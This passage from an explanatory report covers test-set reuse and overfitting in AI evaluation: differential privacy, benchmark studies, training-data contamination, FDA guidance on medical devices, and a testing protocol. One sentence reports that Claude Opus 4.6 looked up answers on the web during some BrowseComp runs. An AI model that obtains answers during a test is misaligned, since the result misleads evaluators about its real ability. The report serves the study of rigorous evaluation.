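The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one holdout case would barely change the probability of any answer. Developers therefore can't tune a model to individual cases. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of large gaps grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on large gaps as a weakness and proposes a method for a wider class of hypotheses.

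The noise is a problem when failures are rare. If a version fails on 20 of 10,000 holdout cases, noise of 0.1 percentage points amounts to 10 failures more or fewer. A pass-or-fail answer is better suited to a test that allows no failures. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder, a similar method that limits what competition leaderboards reveal, has a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

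### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Researchers have reused some image benchmarks for years with less harm than these worst cases suggest. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study that built new test sets for two of them, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. Well-known models had error rates up to 10–15% higher on the new images, but their ranking barely changed, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes. If reuse had caused most of the gap, the more heavily tuned models would probably have fallen in the ranking, so slightly harder images are a more likely explanation.

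A follow-up study of about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle gives cleaner evidence, because the organisers held back test data from the same distribution. It found little overfitting, even though many teams had repeatedly checked their scores on the public part of the test.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches for the best training settings. About 40% of the searches ended with settings that do worse on new data than others they had already tried.

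These results give only weak reassurance about rare failures. A model that misclassifies a fifth of 50,000 images has 10,000 failures, and fixing 20 of them hardly changes its score. If a chatbot fails only 20 times in a test, training on those 20 failures could reduce the measured rate to zero. A stable ranking also does not show that the measured failure rates are right.

Language models can learn a test even if nobody tunes them to it, because published questions and answers may end up in their training data. A model with web access can also find the answers during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in some of its BrowseComp runs. If a model has memorised the right answers to half of a 3,000-case test, those cases provide no evidence about new ones. If it then passes the whole test without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

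Searching the training data for exact copies of the questions can miss translations and paraphrases. Testers can write new questions of the same kind and compare the failure rates, but the new questions must be as difficult as the old ones. Generating variants from old templates takes less work, though results on variants of one template are correlated, as Qiu found with school mathematics problems. Outside testers who use a company's online service send the company their prompts, so they need an agreement that it will not train on those prompts.

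### What the US regulator recommends for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published recommendations on reusing test data, which are not legally binding. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that helps radiologists find abnormalities in scans. If the developers have retrained the algorithm since the last test, the agency encourages newly acquired, independent cases and discourages reuse. Manufacturers who still want to reuse cases should show that this does not unreasonably bias the results. The agency recommends that they:

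- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time;
- set a small, fixed limit on how often they use each case;
- retire scans from outdated equipment or procedures;
- keep the data from everyone outside the assessment team, and release only summary results;
- log every use of the data, including tests whose results they do not report to the agency.

They should also report results separately for reused and new cases. A much lower failure rate on the reused cases would suggest that the algorithm has become tuned to them. The agency does not say how many uses are too many. Drawing each test's cases at random from a large database reduces the overlap between tests. For example, two tests of 2,000 cases each, drawn at random from a database of 20,000, share about 200 cases on average.

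A "predetermined change control plan" describes the changes a manufacturer plans to make to an AI device, how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers keep the test data away from developers and, if they plan to reuse it, explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

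Manufacturers should compare each update with both the original device and the version it replaces. Comparing it only with the version it replaces could allow a gradual decline. If each update is allowed to lose up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could lose 10 points. In one of the agency's examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms but must keep its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's.

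If an update misses its targets, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The agency allows another test if the cause of the failure turns out to be unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable for a problem like a broken cable, but a manufacturer that looks for such causes only when an update fails gives bad updates extra chances to pass.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025, and finishing it is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August 2026, the agency also asked for public comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

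### A working protocol

The following procedure combines these methods for a team that expects to test many versions:

1. Draw a large random sample from recent operation and divide it at random into an open set, a gate set and a sealed set. Give developers the open set with its labels, along with any failures collected elsewhere.
2. Before the first test, write down the failure definition, the target, the maximum number of versions and what developers will learn from each result. Use these to calculate the size of the gate set. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and 20 pass-or-fail answers, it needs 16,851 cases.
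3. Have someone outside the development team run each version on the gate set and log every run. Tell developers only whether the version passed.
4. When a version is ready for release, run it and the current version once on the sealed set. Take the published failure rate and the paired comparison from this run. If the new version fails, draw a new sealed set before testing another candidate.
5. Show developers individual failures only after retiring the whole set that contained them. Removing just the failed cases would bias the test, because the remaining cases would be ones that an earlier version had passed.
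6. Add new random cases from current use in each development cycle, and report their results separately. This check can miss moderate overfitting. If a version fails on 20 of 10,000 reused cases, 2,000 new ones should contain about 4 failures. Finding 8 would suggest twice the failure rate, but 8 or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time.
7. Retire a test set when it has given its planned number of answers, when developers have seen individual cases, or when the answers have leaked. Replace it too if the operational profile has changed.

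Developers can keep running a retired test set to check that old failures have not returned, but they should not use it to estimate the failure rate.
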